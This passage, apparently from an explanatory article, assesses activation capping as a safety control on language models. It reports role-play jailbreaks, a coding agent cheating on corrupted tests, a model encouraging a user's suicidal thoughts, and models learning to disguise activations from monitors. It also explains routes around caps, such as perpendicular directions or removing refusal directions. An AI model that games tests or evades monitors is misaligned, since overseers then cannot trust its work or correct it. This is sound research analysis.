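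The researchers tried several limits and chose the 25th percentile of projections in 912,000 sampled answers. This is close to the projection of the average Assistant answer, as if an aircraft's speed limiter were set near cruising speed instead of at the edge of the envelope. The method therefore probably makes small adjustments to many ordinary answers, although Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes it as stepping in only when activity leaves its normal range.

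### What capping achieved

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without capping, such prompts had produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time across the three models they studied, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the harmful questions alone.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent according to the paper, or roughly 50 per cent according to Anthropic's summary. Even a 60 per cent reduction from those starting rates would leave about 26 to 35 per cent of the attacks successful. This is a large improvement, but an aircraft would not be allowed to fly if its envelope protection failed that often.

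Capping did not lower performance overall on four benchmarks, which covered instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. None of these benchmarks tests how well a model writes a convincing villain, a skill that capping probably weakens because it discourages role-play. The researchers also chose the best layers and limit using the same kinds of tests they report, so the results may be somewhat too favourable.

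They then replayed some worrying conversations. In one, Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. These cases show that capping can help when nobody is attacking the model. But the simulated users sent the same messages as before, while real users would have responded to the new answers.

### Limits on a coding agent

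The Assistant Axis experiments used conversations, with Qwen's step-by-step reasoning switched off. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested capping on an agent that reasons and uses tools. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Impossible tasks were also one of the conditions behind the attack on Hugging Face.

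The agent's recorded sessions averaged about three hours and ran up to 120 turns. Meek and colleagues built a direction from 24 sessions by comparing passages where the model decided to cheat with passages where it decided not to. They then set a maximum for the projection onto this direction, so the software intervened only when the model's activity moved far enough towards cheating.

| Method | Cheating on impossible tasks | Original tasks solved |
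|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 75% |
| Capping | 3% or less | No significant change |
| A different direction, found by optimisation and added constantly | 0% | 82% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | Not compared here |

This result is much better than the one for role-play jailbreaks, perhaps because the researchers built the direction from the same behaviour they wanted to prevent. But written rules worked about as well as capping. Meek and colleagues expect such rules to lose their effect in very long sessions, or when many agents receive conflicting instructions, but they did not test capping on groups of agents. They also used only one model and one main set of agent tasks.

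Steering the model towards the cheating direction while it wrote short stories also made the characters lie more often. Steering away from it had a smaller effect. These results support the idea that some kinds of misbehaviour share a direction, although writing characters who lie is very different from deceiving a user.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

In the example with two numbers, capping changed the activation from (3, 6) to (4.2, 4.4). Its projection onto the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 0.6), stayed at 6.0. A cap on one direction does not limit activity in directions perpendicular to it, and a real model has thousands of these.

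A model can be within the normal range and still misbehave, as one of Lu and colleagues' conversations shows. They told Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading, and its projection fell. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's range. The researchers then asked how to obtain a fake passport, and Qwen refused in only half of the trials. Across their larger experiment, however, activations near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

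A steering experiment can't rule out such routes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied how models give in when users press them to change an answer. It concludes that a direction helps cause this in one Qwen model, but explicitly does not claim to have located the mechanism. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that steering along any direction at a small angle to an axis like Lu and colleagues' also moves activity along that axis. Finding directions with a special effect therefore required comparing candidates with random directions at similar angles.

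More limits could cover more routes, but they would interact. If two directions have a cosine of −0.5, raising the projection onto the first by 2 lowers the projection onto the second by 1. Software would have to satisfy both limits at once, and each new limit would change more of the model's ordinary activity.

### Which conversations are normal?

The limit on the Assistant Axis comes from a sample of English answers, unlike an aircraft's structural limit. Yoo and colleagues tested whether the limit would suit other languages by rebuilding Qwen3-32B's axis in 31 languages.

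Two separately built versions of the English axis had a cosine of 0.969 with each other. The other languages' axes were less closely aligned with the English one, with cosines from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. A push of 1 unit along the English axis therefore moves the model only 0.378 units along the Swahili axis. Two versions of the Swahili axis had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so noise explains little of the gap between the English and Swahili axes.

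The limit itself transferred worse. The model's average ordinary state was above the English limit in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so software using that limit would treat the model's usual behaviour in those languages as abnormal. Yoo and colleagues worked this out from average activity and did not test how the limit would change the model's answers.

They did test steering, and there the choice of axis made little difference. Across nine languages, strong steering towards the Assistant cut harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak from 51.1 to 22.9 per cent, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. When the researchers steered away from the Assistant, each language's own axis increased harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. So a slightly wrong direction may be less of a problem than a wrong limit. (A language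 model translated all the prompts, and nobody checked the translations.)

Meek and colleagues had a similar experience when they moved from programming to ordinary written tasks. Their directions still reduced cheating, but activity was distributed differently, so they set aside 91 of their 400 examples to choose new limits. Choosing new limits took few examples, but somebody first has to notice that the domain has changed.

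What is normal for a model may also change as a conversation gets longer. Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to the Assistant, but their conversations had at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations on long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially from their usual character. Summarising the earlier session did not reliably reset the drift, but a single reminder largely did. The sessions came from other models' transcripts, so the study doesn't show how far a model would drift in its own session. It also doesn't show whether capping would help, because it measured drift in the models' answers rather than in their internal activations.

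### More training

Training a model after a limit is set could move its activity along the old direction, as happened with emergent misalignment, and the limit might still catch that. Training could also change what the direction means, so that the software would keep limiting a quantity that no longer had much to do with harm.

The evidence on the second problem is mixed. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical main components of persona space in Gemma before and after its training as an assistant, so these components survived a major change in the model. However, the first component clearly separated the Assistant from other characters in Llama 3.3 70B but not in Llama 3.1 70B. Because the first component may mean something else in another model, the researchers recommend building the axis directly from the Assistant's average activity.

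Training could also teach a model to misbehave without crossing the limit. Meek and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to disguise their activations from monitors, and advise developers not to train against such monitors. If a developer kept the limit in place during training and rewarded every passed test, the training might favour ways of cheating that the limit doesn't affect.

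It is also unclear whether the capping results hold for larger models. The experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues note that none of them was among the leading models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* suggests that some directions appear only as models grow, so a list of directions from a small model may be incomplete for a larger one.

### How to test a limit

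To show that a limit holds outside the data it was set on, researchers would have to choose the direction, layers and threshold before testing and keep them unchanged. They could then test the capped model in other languages, in sessions lasting days, in groups of agents and after further training. They would learn most from measuring how often the model does harm while its activity along that direction stays within the limit, because this harm arises in ways the limit doesn't block.

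They would also need people or programs to attack the capped model deliberately. Lu and colleagues used an existing set of role-play jailbreaks, none of them designed to get round a cap. As with the repairs to KataGo, a fair test would use new attackers, trained to cause harm while keeping the projection in its normal range.

Even a limit that passed testing would protect people only when the operator applied it. The 2024 refusal experiments show that anyone with a model's weights can find and remove a direction that makes the model safer.
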